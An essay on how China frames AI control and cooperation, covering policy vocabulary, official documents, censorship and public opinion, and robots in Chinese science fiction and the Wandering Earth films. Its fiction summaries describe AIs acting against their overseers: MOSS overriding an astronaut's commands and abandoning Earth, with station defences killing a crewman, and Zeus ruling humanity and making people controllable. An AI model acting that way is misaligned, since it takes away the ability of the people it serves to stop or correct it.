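# How China talks about controlling AI and cooperating on it: fiction, opinion polls and policy

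## Who speaks about AI in China, and in which words

Artificial intelligence became a national priority in China in July 2017, when the State Council (国务院), the country's cabinet, issued its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (新一代人工智能发展规划, 2017). The plan set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Since then, officials have written rules for recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and chatbots, and Chinese companies have built models that come close to the best American ones. People have also begun to discuss publicly whether humans can keep such systems under control, who should control them, and what living with them will be like. Party leaders, engineers, reporters, taxi drivers and novelists all take part, though some can speak far more freely than others. They share a small set of Chinese terms whose meanings tend to be blurred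 in English translation.

### One failure, three stories

A framing is a way of presenting an issue that picks out a problem, a cause, someone responsible and a remedy. Suppose the software running a city's driverless taxis ignores an order to stop, and the cars block the main roads for a morning. A reporter could tell this story in three ways, all of which could be accurate. In the first, a machine rebels because engineers built something they could not stop, and the remedy is research on control or a halt to development. In the second, a company's managers skipped tests to beat a rival, and the remedy is fines and inspections. In the third, the state lost order as crowds gathered, rumours spread and officials could not clear the streets, and the remedy is tighter licensing and stricter control of what people post.

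Foreign journalists often write that California fears AI will rebel, while Beijing fears it will cause disorder. In *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (The Straits Times, 2026), Lily Kuo contrasted Silicon Valley's fear of an unstoppable AI with an imagined scene in which Beijing might simply pull the plug, black out the internet and detain those responsible. An essay that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published in September 2026 is firmer evidence of Beijing's concerns. According to Thorbecke's *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (2026), Chen was most concerned about social stability, which deepfakes, influence operations and "cognitive warfare" could ruin. He ranked cyber threats second and did not mention human extinction. *Shooting the Suns*, in The Ideas Letter, connects this outlook to the Party concept of *shehui guanli* ("managing society"),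 which holds that society is naturally unstable and that the state must regulate and monitor it to prevent *luan* (disorder).

A security minister's job is to worry about disorder, but other people in China talk about AI in other terms. *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* (Sheehan, 2026) describes a letter that a Wuhan taxi company published in June 2024 about the robotaxis of the technology company Baidu. The taxi company accused tech firms of monopolising resources and "snatching the rice bowls" of drivers. This complaint about corporate greed became a top trending topic on Chinese social media.

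### The speakers

Xi Jinping and the Politburo set the line in short formulas, which ministries then turn into policy. Accounts differ on how much these formulas settle. The newsletter essay *Mandate of AI* argues that in China the state defines the future and uses the AI industry as one of its instruments. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, another newsletter essay, instead emphasizes that not all policy comes from Xi, that scholars help frame it, and that Beijing does not fully control the companies. The second view fits the ministries' record better, since they have not agreed among themselves.

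According to Sheehan, the science ministry drove early AI policy through the 2017 plan. Between 2021 and 2023, the most important rules came from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the Party's main internet regulator, which focuses mainly on online content. After ChatGPT appeared, the leadership decided that a content regulator should not have the main say over AI. It gave a coordinating role to the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning ministry, probably in the second half of 2023. Sheehan warns that some of this is hearsay. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a cycle in which control and growth have competed in Chinese AI policy since 2017, with the balance shifting according to the leaders' confidence in Chinese technology and the state of the economy.

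Standards bodies rank lower and fill in the detail. The most important one for AI is TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, which also publishes the AI Safety Governance Framework. Its documents matter because Chinese regulators often begin with a vague requirement and make it precise over several years. For example, the duty to label AI-generated content first appeared in a 2021 regulation, but officials did not fully define it until 2025.

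Sheehan (2024) argues in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that Chinese scientists and scholars have more influence than their American counterparts, because academics fill the government's advisory bodies while business leaders are neither eager nor able to shape public debate. Gao Wen, who directs a major AI laboratory, has led a Politburo study session on AI. Think tanks sit between the scientists and the ministries, and they also borrow from fiction. A white paper on AI security from a leading Chinese think tank, excerpted in DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), begins its account of public worry about AI with the three laws of robotics that the novelist Isaac Asimov proposed in 1942.

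Chinese state media are less uniform than their reputation suggests. On 10 September 2026 Guangming Online carried a *Global Times* report in which three researchers at the American company Anthropic warned that out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within the decade. Cowhig (2026) translated the report in *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*. Within a week the *Global Times* was attacking an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had called for slower AI development and tighter export controls on China, as a "Cold War script". Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, then quoted Chinese experts who thought both sides of the American debate wanted to contain China. State media could therefore report the danger itself, but became hostile when a warning was combined with a policy against China. Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What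 Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, reach much the same conclusion. They also found that the wider Chinese technology and policy community was sceptical of a slowdown, a milder position than that of the foreign ministry, which dismissed the essay as "fearmongering".

The online public and fiction writers have no seat on any committee. Officials monitor online posts and license fiction for publication.

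### 安全, 可控 and 失控

The word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". English-speaking specialists usually use "safety" for preventing harm that an AI system might do and "security" for protecting the system from attack. A Chinese speaker who says *anquan* can mean either or both. Official usage is broader still. In 2024 TC260 issued a standard on the *anquan* of generative AI, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated. The standard lists more than 30 risks, including widely recognised ones such as algorithmic bias and leaks of personal data. It also has guidelines on how a model should answer questions about China's political system and a clause on the supply-chain security of the underlying hardware. CSET judged that a later draft, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, dealt primarily with content the Communist Party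 finds objectionable.

Translation can suggest agreement where there may be none. In December 2024 DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and other companies signed a pledge on 人工智能安全, translated as "AI safety" in the English version. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) treats the pledge as a perfect example of imagined convergence, and contrasts it with the claim by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that China cares about the same safety risks as Americans do. The order of words in a name can also mislead. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) has studied the China AI Safety and Development Association, China's answer to the AI safety institutes of other countries. The association's English name puts "safety" before "development", but its Chinese name puts 发展, "development", first.

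*Anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", but the surrounding text often helps clarify the meaning. In July 2024 the Party leadership called for a system to oversee AI *anquan*. The clause appeared in a subsection on public security, after food and drug safety and biosafety, while concerns about AI-generated content appeared in a different section. Sheehan concluded from this placement that the leaders had large-scale threats to the public in mind, though he could not tell which ones.

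*Kekong* (可控), "controllable", is harder. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Forum: Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* (2026), notes that it may refer to political control, to cybersecurity or to a preference for domestic technology. It can also mean that a human being is able to stop the machine. The compound 自主可控, "autonomous and controllable", is a stock phrase for technological self-reliance, and it turns up in the title of the journal series in which Liu, Yang and Gao (2021), in an article on the ethical supervision of AI (我国人工智能伦理监管需求分析及对策研究), discussed machine rights, trust and liability. (The Gao is Gao Wen.)

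*Shikong* (失控), "loss of control", is an everyday word used of a skidding car, a lost temper or a crowd that the police cannot hold. In AI policy it can mean a system that people can no longer direct or stop, but readers have to infer that from the context. Even specialists disagree about particular cases. *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (The New York Times, 2026) reported Xi's use of the word at a Politburo meeting in January 2026 as a warning about AI. Arcesati reads the same remarks as about future technologies in general, and dates Xi's first known use of the word for AI specifically to a speech in July 2026.

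Four characters from the 2017 plan show what hangs on all this. The State Council wanted the applications of AI to be 安全可控. The translators of DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) wrote "secure and controllable" here, although elsewhere in the same document they had turned 安全 into "safe". Spelled out, the phrase could be either of these:

- AI applications must not hurt people, and people must be able to stop them.
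- AI applications must withstand attack, and China must not depend on foreigners for them.

If the first reading is right, the work is to test how systems behave and make sure the off switch works, and foreign laboratories could help. Under the second, the work is to develop domestic chips and vet suppliers, and foreign laboratories are part of the problem. The second reading fits this sentence better, because the sentence also includes the goals of leading in theory and occupying the "commanding heights" of technology. But the same four characters appear again later in the plan, right after a passage on jobs and social ethics, where the first reading is more natural.

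Experts also disagree about what the longer slogan, "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", means, and the wording alone doesn't settle it. Sheehan thinks that for years the leaders who used it had national security and sovereign control in mind. The newsletter *AI Safety in China #20* interpreted its use in a 2025 essay as a sign of concern about losing control of AI.

### From "controllable" to "under human control"

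The 2017 plan is the earliest of the major official texts on AI, and its wording on control is loose. The State Council asked for development within a "controllable" range and for the ability to assess and control AI *anquan* by 2025, but did not say whether users, regulators or the nation should have that control. It came closer to the idea of a rebellious machine when it listed 机器人异化, "robot alienation", among the problems that countries should study together. The plan does not explain the phrase, but 异化 is also the Chinese Marxist term for people's own creations coming to dominate them.

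In 2019 the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance (国家新一代人工智能治理专业委员会) issued eight *Governance Principles* (新一代人工智能治理原则). One was 安全可控 ("safe and controllable"), and another was "harmony and friendliness", which included harmony between humans and machines. The committee was clearer about control in its *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (新一代人工智能伦理规范), issued on the science ministry's website in September 2021. Under the heading "controllable and trustworthy", it wrote "ensure that AI is always under human control" (确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下). It also wrote that people should have the right to refuse an AI service, and to leave an interaction or halt a system's operation at any time.

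Sheehan sees this as the first hint that worries about the most advanced AI had reached Chinese policy. That may be right, but the rights listed next to the sentence look as much like consumer protection as protection against AI escaping human control. The norms also had little force. CSET notes in the introduction to its translation, *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), that the committee specified no means of enforcement and no punishments. But Xi repeated the wording in October 2023 in the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's statement of principles for international rules.

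Xue Lan, the Tsinghua University scholar who chaired the committee, presents control as a way to keep development going. Explaining why the committee acted, Xue said in an interview on the university's website (清华大学) that small problems, if ignored, can pile up until the whole of society opposes a technology and its development stops.

### Guidance, censorship and silence

The fear of public opposition also shapes what people in China get to read about AI. The 2017 plan closes with a section on "public opinion guidance" (舆论引导), in which the State Council told old and new media to publicise progress in AI so that its healthy development would become "a consensus in all of society". Elsewhere in the plan, it encouraged popular-science writing about AI. The 2021 committee asked people neither to underestimate nor to exaggerate ethical risks. In the spring of 2026 the state newspaper *Science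 and Technology Daily* applied *kekong* (controllable) to public anxiety as well, in the headline "AI Must be Controllable, and Technological Anxiety Must Also be Controllable".

Public criticism of AI in China has limits. Vivian Wang of The New York Times reported that crashes involving self-driving cars drew wide attention online before censors removed the posts, and that state media compared worries about taxi drivers' jobs to the Luddite movement. China permits no independent trade unions, and unions have been among the loudest critics of AI in the West. Wang wrote that officials who promote AI as an economic engine may be silencing the pessimists.

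In China, a printed book needs a number that only approved publishing houses can obtain, and a film needs a permit before cinemas may show it. The regulators for both answer to the Party's propaganda department. Web-novel platforms screen the serials they carry. A published story about a robot uprising therefore shows that such a story was acceptable at the time, but readers cannot tell how many others editors rejected or authors were too cautious to write.

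For the same reason, silence is weak evidence of agreement. There would be few public protests against AI in China if most people were content with it, but also if many were angry and censors were efficient. Someone told Sheehan that taxi drivers had organised a kind of strike by repeatedly hailing Wuhan's robotaxis and cancelling at the last minute until the system stopped working. Sheehan searched for any trace of this online and found none. The story may have been a rumour, or censors may have removed it unusually thoroughly.

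Private conversations sometimes provide evidence that public sources lack. Sheehan asked about a dozen people who advise on Chinese AI policy to rank seven risks, first in early 2024 and again in early 2026. The effect on jobs rose from sixth place to second, almost level with misinformation. Sheehan calls the exercise "very unscientific", and the views of a dozen insiders don't show what the public thinks. Sheehan and Zhuang also heard influential advisers privately express interest in slowing AI down when official statements were scornful of the idea.

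Wang offers plainer reasons than censorship for Chinese optimism about AI, including free chatbots, useful services and a technology-led modernisation so fast that many Chinese people are used to great change. China's leaders still learn what people are angry about, despite the censorship, because the state monitors complaints so closely. Several members of the policy community told Sheehan, independently of one another, that the Wuhan affair made officials take the threat to jobs seriously.

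## Robots and thinking machines in Chinese science fiction since 1978

Chinese writers were asking whether people could live with thinking machines long before China had an AI policy. In November 2020 the Berggruen Institute's research centre at Peking University and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge held an online seminar on Chinese science fiction about AI. In the published summary, the Berggruen Institute's *AI Narratives in Contemporary Chinese Science Fictions*, the scholar Wu Yan describes how these stories changed. In the older ones, robots were obedient servants that also helped to educate people. Between 1978 and 1983 some authors began to consider what moral code a robot should follow. Later generations of writers worried that an AI might disguise itself or rebel.

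### Servants and teachers

Robots appeared in Chinese stories well before 1978. In February 1963 a newspaper for young readers printed "Brain Broadcasting Station", in which Cai Jingfeng and Zhao Shizhou imagined information flowing freely between people and machines. Xiao Jianheng mentioned cybernetics in "A Strange Robot Dog", another 1960s story discussed in *Integrating Humans with Machines* (2024). The Chinese word for cybernetics is 控制论, literally "theory of control".

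Publishers treated science fiction as a way of teaching science to children. AI had a poor reputation. According to Noema's *The Ancient Imagination Behind China's AI Ambition*, critics under Soviet influence had dismissed it as a pseudoscience in the 1950s and 1960s. Researchers founded the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence in 1981 partly to separate their field from pseudoscience and science fiction.

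The best-known robot of the early reform years was still a servant. Iron Egg, the household robot in Ye Yonglie's *Little Smarty Travels to the Future* (小灵通漫游未来, 1978), does all the chores in a world without scarcity. The book sold more than 1.5 million copies, according to the scholar Rui Kunze. Virginia Conn, a specialist in Chinese science fiction interviewed for Domino Theory's *The Robotics of Liberation and Control*, points out that the robot frees the mother of the family from housework, so she can work as a researcher.

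In Xiao Jianheng's "Professor Shalom's Mistake" (沙洛姆教授的迷误), published in December 1980 in *People's Literature*, the country's leading literary magazine, a professor tries to use robots to reform a street child and fails. The literary historian Zhan Ling quotes the story's lesson in *1980年代前期中國科幻小說的轉型* (詹, 2014), that machines can never simulate a person's distinctive temperament and complicated psychology. The professor's mistake is to expect too much of his machines, and the implied remedy is to leave raising children to people. Xiao was not hostile to technology, and Wu credits him with bringing algorithms and machine learning into Chinese robot stories.

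### A wife who always obeys

Wei Yahua, a journalist from Xi'an, went further in a story about a man and his robot wife. The first part appeared in the magazine *Beijing Literature* in January 1981, and a sequel followed in 1982. English readers know the two together as "Conjugal Happiness in the Arms of Morpheus". Ballentine (2014) recounts the plot in detail in *Liu Cixin's Wandering Path to Apocalyptic Transcendence*.

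In a future China, population laws allow only one child in each family to marry a human. The Universal Robot Company, working with the government, supplies the others with robot spouses. A young scientist chooses a wife called Lili. The salesman promises the scientist that he will be "her monarch, her god" and explains that she can love only him and will die when he does.

Lili's obedience ruins him. He makes her imitate a cat and lick dishes clean, beats her for small accidents and calls this a test of her devotion. Because he is used to a wife who never objects, he loses his temper with everyone else and quarrels with a policeman and with his boss. One night, after he has ordered her to keep pouring him drinks, his irreplaceable research notes on a new source of power are destroyed. He decides to divorce her.

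Accounts differ on who destroyed the notes. Ballentine writes that the drunken husband burned them. According to SF Encyclopedia's entry *Wei Yahua*, Lili destroyed them by following his orders literally. The encyclopedia's version fits the trial better, since the husband blames Lili's programming and her lawyer argues that the husband was at fault. Lili interrupts the lawyer to apologise and begs her husband to take her back, and he withdraws the case.

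Wei said he was demonstrating flaws in Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, under which a robot may not harm people, must obey them unless that would cause harm, and must otherwise protect itself. SF Encyclopedia takes this claim as a joke, and as a way to satisfy editors who wanted stories to teach some science. But the story does show a real flaw, because a machine that always obeys is only as safe as the person giving the orders. Lili works exactly as her makers intended, and the result is a disaster. The state controls who may marry whom, the company controls what Lili can feel, and the husband controls everything she does.

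In the sequel, a scientist named Cheng Zhe advises the husband to change the trace elements in Lili's diet, which will loosen her programming. The husband also gives her a library that includes Rousseau, Montesquieu and Hegel. She reads the books, concludes that she does not love him, and asks for a divorce herself. The court grants it over the company representative's objections. Wei treats this as a liberation, and ends with Cheng Zhe lecturing the husband on freedom and democracy. An engineer today might well call it a loss of control, since a product has escaped both its owner and its manufacturer.

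The story reveals less about Chinese attitudes to AI than its plot suggests. SF Encyclopedia observes that the courtroom arguments draw more on China's recently revised marriage law than on any idea about machines, and readers at the time took the stories as an attack on Chinese society. Zhan offers a reading closer to the robot theme, that a being with no soul that knows only obedience cannot be a companion to a human.

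### What critics would allow

Wei's first story won a prize from *Beijing Literature*, but in 1982 critics turned on science fiction and singled him out. They also attacked Ye Yonglie, who had written about a ruthless egoist whose cloned son inherits his selfishness and murders him for money. One critic asked where humanity's bright future would be if science developed in such a terrible way. Zhan explains that a story about cloning could provoke this reaction because the Party had staked the country's recovery after the Cultural Revolution on science and technology, and a writer who doubted that science brought progress could seem politically suspect.

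In October 1983 the Party leadership began a campaign against "spiritual pollution". Officials of the popular-science association named science fiction as one of the worst problems in their field. The engineer Mao Yisheng accused science-fiction writers of spreading "so-called humanism" and the theory that socialism, too, can produce alienation (异化), a term the State Council would apply to robots in 2017. By 1986 only one science-fiction magazine was left in China, partly because of politics and partly because the government had told magazines to cover their own costs. Wei and Ye both moved on to other kinds of writing.

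This evidence makes it hard to confirm Wu's account of a public growing concerned about the morals of machines. A review of Hua Li's history of the period, *Chinese Science Fiction during the Post-Mao Cultural Thaw* (2024), lists a lack of critical awareness of ethical problems in the genre among the book's topics. Zhan also found that few stories questioned progress and that critics mostly ignored those that did. The examples of Wei and Xiao show that an author could publish a sceptical robot story in a leading magazine around 1981, but not that many people shared the worry.

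Darker stories returned as the genre recovered. In Han Song's novel *Red Star Over America* (2000), China has become the dominant power of 2066 by submitting to Amando, an AI that plans everyone's life and looks after their happiness. Nummi (2022), in *Sociotechnical Imaginaries in Contemporary Chinese Science Fiction*, recounts that Amando is of little use once extraterrestrials land and claim China. Amando fails people who depend on it, rather than seizing power over them by force.

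### Machines that learn

At the 2020 seminar the critic Sanfeng, a colleague of Wu's, linked recent fiction to a change in the technology. For decades the main approach to AI was symbolic. Programmers wrote explicit logical rules and the machine applied them. Connectionism, which displaced it, uses networks loosely modelled on the brain that adjust themselves as they process examples. Sanfeng cites *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* by the American writer Ted Chiang as the pioneering example in fiction. He says Xia Jia, Hao Jingfang, Chen Qiufan and Mu Ming have also tried to trace how a mind might emerge from such a network.

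Lili's first disaster comes from a rule, and anyone who reads the rule can see the problem, but with a machine that learns, people have to ask what it learned and from whom. The novelist Fei Dao, who also teaches literature at Tsinghua University, compared humans and AI to parent and child, because an AI forms its principles from data that humans give it. He thought that trust and coexistence could be extremely difficult if the two developed different values. His example was MOSS, the computer in the film *The Wandering Earth*, which calculates that abandoning the people on Earth is rational.

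Among Chinese science fiction writers, Hao Jingfang has written about AI in the most detail. She won a Hugo Award in 2016 for *Folding Beijing*, and in 2017 she began researching AI and employment at the China Development Research Foundation. That year she also published *Humanity's Other Shore* (人之彼岸), six stories that range roughly from present-day apps to superintelligence. *Nonhuman Sentience and the SF Other* (Huang 2024) compares the collection with Asimov's robot stories and translates long passages from it.

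In Hao's "Where Are You", Ren Yi's company sells Doppelganger, a program that digitises its owner along forty dimensions and imitates their speech and personality when they are busy. During a quarrel, Ren Yi's own copy tries to comfort his girlfriend Susu in his voice before he can speak. He feels as if somebody else were taking his happiness, and Susu is not comforted because the program makes him seem insincere. The software works as advertised, and the harm comes from Ren Yi letting it handle a part of his life that he should have handled himself. Customers largely stay away from the product, so Hao allows that people can notice the problem and refuse.

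"The Problem of Love" is closer to Wei's story, as it also has a robot in a family home and a legal case. *Automated Care in a Domestic Space*, an article on the story, points out that Hao reversed the usual pattern in which a man buys a female robot. Her robot housekeeper, Chen Da, is male. The plot centers on an attack. It is unclear who was responsible, and Chen Da falls under suspicion. The Lin family was already unhappy. The son hates Chen Da for being closer to his father than he is. The daughter relies on Chen Da as her best friend until she sees him open his chest and take out the batteries from where a heart would be.

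Chen Da monitors the Lin family's bodies and infers their moods from the data. He can also join an online community of far more powerful AIs, "the gods", who believe that humans are only statistics and that computational psychology can predict them reliably. The literary scholar Ban Wang, whom Huang quotes, calls this method a travesty of psychoanalysis because it leaves out everything about a family that cannot be measured. Part of the danger lies in the machines, which do not wish to hurt anyone but are confident about people they misunderstand. The Lins also contribute to it by giving a machine the task of holding them together. Humans and the gods end up living in separate worlds and have little to say to each other.

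Hao takes the separation furthest in "Humanity's Island". A spaceship captain, Kai Ke, returns after more than a century in frozen sleep and finds a global network called Zeus governing the Earth. Citizens have chips in their brains that make them cleverer and dampen their emotions. They are civilised and calm and do whatever Zeus tells them. Zeus argues that free will is a misconception, since a decision is merely one outcome among several probabilities. It says it wants a world that is "balanced, efficient, and fully controllable". The collection appeared in a year when officials were asking for controllable AI, but the AI in this story wants to make people controllable. Kai Ke sees no way to reform Zeus or switch it off, and takes some of the population to an island beyond its reach.

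In an essay printed with the stories, Hao says she worries less about computers becoming like people than about people becoming like computers, once they believe that data can capture everything about them. She recommends a return to faith in human beings, a moral remedy that offers regulators little guidance.

In "Choice of the City" (2023), by the urban planner Gu Shi, an AI named YU, after the legendary tamer of floods, runs the emergency response to catastrophic flooding. The heroine, also a planner, discovers that YU guides her quickly when her child is with her and slowly when she is alone, and that it abandons the old and the sick. At a Beijing event in March 2026, described in The World of Chinese's *Seven Chinese Sci-Fi Writers You Should Be Reading in 2026* (2026), Gu asked whether people should face climate change together or give power to those most likely to survive. Better engineering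 alone would not answer her question, because it is about what a society wants its rescue system to do.

Other writers are friendlier to machines. In *Goodnight, Melancholy* (Xia 2017), the narrator sews a small, cotton-stuffed walking companion called Lindy, holds her hand, and remembers how she trembled when she first stepped onto the floor. Nummi reads the story as a vision of emotionally intelligent AI. The person looks after the machine, and living together seems possible because neither has to master the other. According to the critic Zhao Yao of Jilin University, Chen Qiufan's collection *Algorithms for Life* (人生算法) is mainly about the good and bad that AI brings out in human nature, rather than the threat it poses.

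The AIs in the anthology *Artificial Gods* (2020), which has 14 stories by 12 authors, range from powerful destroyers to innocent creatures, according to SHINE's *Science fiction writers imagine an AI future*. The anthology's editor, Liu Weijia, recalled that many people thought worries about AI were groundless until 2016, when the program AlphaGo defeated a champion at the board game Go.

In a 2026 article on coming-of-age stories (当代中国科幻小说的青春叙事及其诗学精神流变), Zhan argues that writers in this century have moved from seeing technology and people as opponents to seeing them as living in symbiosis (共生). Xia's story fits this trend well, but Hao's collection does not. At the seminar, Sanfeng said he hoped fiction could calm a fearful public, but his example of people and AI living together for mutual benefit was *The Stories of Ibis*, by the Japanese novelist Hiroshi Yamamoto.

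### Liu Cixin and others outside their fiction

Liu Cixin, the author of *The Three-Body Problem*, is the Chinese science-fiction writer whom journalists most often ask about the future. His remarks on AI are brief and fairly cautious. In *Chinese sci-fi literature leader Liu Cixin ponders humanity's future with AI* (2024), an interview with the state newspaper *Global Times*, he expected AI to replace human workers in many fields in the short term. In the long term, he thought its intelligence might approach or surpass that of humans, with profound effects on how people live and understand the world. He hoped to write about this but added that an AI might replace him first. He also called himself a firm optimist about humanity's future, as long as people keep exploring and do not settle for comfort.

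He has sounded less cheerful elsewhere. In a recommendation for *Artificial Gods*, he wrote that people are poor at imagining what AI will bring, and that a civilisation created by AI could be beyond imagining. In a video message to the 2026 event in Beijing, he said machines were becoming more intelligent "while humans are growing more disoriented". He does not mention rebellion or recommend a policy in any of these statements.

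Liu Cixin's novels are poor evidence for his views on AI. The superior intelligence in the *Three-Body* trilogy is extraterrestrial, and Huang reads the aliens as embodiments of an amoral universe that clashes with human morality. Liu describes himself as an optimist, although a reader who took the books as forecasts would expect a pessimist.

Baoshu, who wrote an authorised sequel to the trilogy, was more direct at the seminar about strong AI, meaning a machine that equals or exceeds the human mind in general. He would not rule it out, and described it as dreadful and close to divine. He doubted that neural networks would achieve it by imitating human thought, and expected it to require a radically different design. Since he spoke in 2020, neural networks have come much further than he thought likely. Chen Qiufan trained a language model on his earlier work and had it write the delirious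 passages of his story "State of Trance". He told the Beijing audience that living writing must now come from what AI cannot copy, such as a writer's memories, fears and anger.

### The dispute over "Chineseness"

The seminar's organisers also asked what distinguishes Chinese science fiction from Western science fiction. Xia Jia denied any essential "Chineseness" and attributed the differences to China's experience of modernisation, including a revolution in which poor and marginal people took an active part. Chen Qiufan stressed how much the genre owes to the West. He said his generation began by imitating foreign authors, and he called adding Chinese phrases or symbols to a Western form laboured and superficial. He would rather imagine a Chinese order of science and technology, which nobody has yet worked out. Baoshu accepted "Chineseness" as a description but not as a rule. He saw recurring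 themes in Chinese works, including lineage, filial piety, the Way of Heaven and a grand sense of history.

Writers and critics have argued since at least the early 1980s about how to make Chinese science fiction distinctively Chinese. In 1982 the Japanese critic Takeda Masaya complained that it had Chinese names and places but did not feel Chinese. The following year Tong Enzheng published "The Death of the World's First Robot", adapted from the ancient Daoist book *Liezi*. In the original tale, a craftsman named Yan Shi presents a king with an artificial man, which winks at the royal concubines. The king is furious, and Yan Shi saves his own life by taking the figure apart to prove that it is only leather, wood and paint. In 1991 the Taiwanese writer Lü Yingzhong called for a "Chinese-style science fiction" based on classical literature. He also advised authors to consider what Western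 readers were used to.

Huang thinks that a style designed to look different from the West, as this advice recommends, is still defined by the West and reduces Chinese culture to a timeless, exotic essence. In *Sinofuturism and Chinese Science Fiction*, Virginia Conn makes a related complaint about foreigners who project their own hopes and fears of the future onto China. Baoshu now seems to want to escape the old images as well. At the 2026 event he hoped to portray a China beyond the cliché of an "ancient civilization", one committed to "a shared future for humanity", which is also a favourite slogan of Chinese diplomacy.

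Huang's comparison of Hao with Asimov offers a way to test these views. Asimov disliked what he called the "Frankenstein complex", the stock plot of robots destroying their creator, and he wrote robots that grow more human as they become more intelligent. In "The Bicentennial Man" the robot Andrew campaigns for legal recognition as a human being and has surgery to become one. In "…That Thou Art Mindful of Him" (1974) engineers tell two robots to give priority to the best-qualified humans, and the robots conclude that they are the best-qualified humans, so even their rebellion uses a human idea of rank. Hao's machines, by contrast, lose interest in emotion, freedom and the physical world as they improve.

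In this pair, the American author, Asimov, imagines people and machines growing together, while the Chinese author, Hao, imagines them drifting apart. This is the reverse of what a contrast between Eastern harmony and Western fear would predict. The comparison is narrow, though, because it covers only one writer on each side, several decades apart. Asimov was reacting against earlier robot stories, while Hao was writing after the arrival of big data and had a research job that made her think about unemployment. Huang attributes the contrast to these circumstances, which supports Xia's view that history matters more than essence.

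Chen has a point too, because Hao refers directly to the Three Laws in "The Problem of Love", as Wei had done in 1981. Baoshu's themes are harder to test. Filial feeling is certainly central to Hao's "Immortality Hospital", in which Qian Rui visits his dying mother and then finds another, seemingly healthy mother at home. The hospital has secretly replaced her with a clone that has a computer chip in its brain. He rejects the clone as cold and false but later learns that he is a clone himself. But Asimov's first robot story, "Robbie", is also about a family. In it, a little girl is inconsolable when her parents send her robot back to the factory.

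## MOSS, the computer in the Wandering Earth films

The best-known AI in Chinese cinema is MOSS, a computer that commands a space station in *The Wandering Earth* (流浪地球). Frant Gwo directed the film, which opened at Chinese New Year in 2019. It took about $700 million worldwide, about 99 percent of it in China (4.66 billion yuan). A prequel, *The Wandering Earth 2*, opened at Chinese New Year in 2023 and took about $615 million. On the Chinese review site Douban, 1.2 million users gave the prequel an average of 8.3 out of 10, and the first film's average settled at 7.9. The first part of a third film is due in February 2027.

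Liu Cixin wrote the story behind the films and helped produce both. But Gwo based the first film on an episode that takes up about five paragraphs of the story, and the screenwriters invented MOSS, so MOSS is poor evidence of what Liu thinks about AI.

### A computer gives up on the Earth

In the first film, the Sun is expanding and will soon swallow the Earth. The United Earth Government has built 10,000 giant engines to push the planet to the Alpha Centauri system. The journey will take 2,500 years, according to *Not All Who Wander* (Sorg and Pearce, 2019). Half of humanity, chosen mostly by lottery, lives in underground cities. The other half died when the engines stopped the Earth's rotation and the surface froze. MOSS runs a space station that travels with the planet to help it navigate. One of the crew is Liu Peiqiang, a Chinese astronaut who is about to go home to his son after seventeen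 years.

As the Earth passes Jupiter, a surge in Jupiter's gravity causes earthquakes that shut down many of the engines, and the Earth begins to fall towards Jupiter. Rescue teams restart most of the engines, but their combined thrust is too weak. MOSS calculates that the Earth cannot be saved, as Obieg's *Space Technology and Chinese Science Non-Fiction* also records. MOSS decides to use the station as an ark that will leave the Earth and carry the planet's life forms to a new world. It keeps the crew in hibernation and broadcasts a last message to the people below.

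Liu breaks out of hibernation and tries to stop the departure. The station's automatic defences kill Makarov, the Russian colleague helping him. When Liu reaches the control room, MOSS cancels his commands. He accuses it of deserting, and it replies that the world government has authorised the plan.

Meanwhile Liu's son, Liu Qi, thinks of a way to save the Earth. Jupiter has been pulling away the Earth's air, which has mixed with Jupiter's hydrogen, and igniting the mixture could push the Earth clear. Liu Peiqiang persuades the government to broadcast an appeal for help, although MOSS doubts the plan will work. Rescue crews who had given up turn their trucks around and help fire the engine, but the flame does not ignite the gas. According to TV Tropes, a fan-written wiki, Liu Peiqiang then switches off the control room's fire extinguishers and burns the computer with a bottle of vodka. He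 flies the station into the flame and dies setting off the explosion that saves the Earth.

Liu has no working off switch, so he has to destroy the machine, and he also destroys the ark. If the explosion had failed, neither humanity nor the life MOSS meant to carry away would have survived. The film never shows whether MOSS's estimate was wrong or Liu was very lucky.

### The 550W and digital life

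The prequel begins in 2044, while the engines are still under construction. The world government has banned a rival scheme, the Digital Life Project, which would copy human minds into computers so that people could live on without bodies. The scheme's supporters attack the space elevator that supplies work on the Moon, and several countries abandon the engine project. UTS's *The Wandering Earth II* (2023) notes that in the film China favours moving the Earth and the Americans favour digital life.

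MOSS starts out as the 550W, the most powerful in a series of quantum computers (turned upside down, "550W" reads "MOSS"). *The Ignition of Species Being*, a Marxist reading of the prequel, points to a brief news announcement in the film that the 550 series has built 5,321 engines in fourteen years, making its own decisions and replacing a great many industrial workers. Zhou Zhezhi, China's envoy to the world government, sighs that "these things" will replace everyone sooner or later. The government gives the machines more work because the deadline is close and they are good at it, and nobody in the film treats this as the moment when people lost control.

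The engineer Tu Hengyu has kept a two-minute digital sample of his dead daughter, Yaya. Against orders, he uploads it to the 550W to give her a complete digital life. The engines on the Moon then explode, and the Moon starts falling towards the Earth. To save the planet, astronauts must blow up the Moon with nuclear weapons while engineers restart the internet, which the Earth's engines need in order to fire together. Tu uploads a copy of his own mind before he drowns in a flooded data centre in Beijing, with the restart unfinished. The copy finds Yaya inside the network, and together they restart the server in time.

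This makes the film's attitude to digital life less clear than the debate between China and America suggests. UTS concludes that, for Liu Cixin, there is no civilisation without humanity. But two digital people save the Earth, and the audience is meant to care about them.

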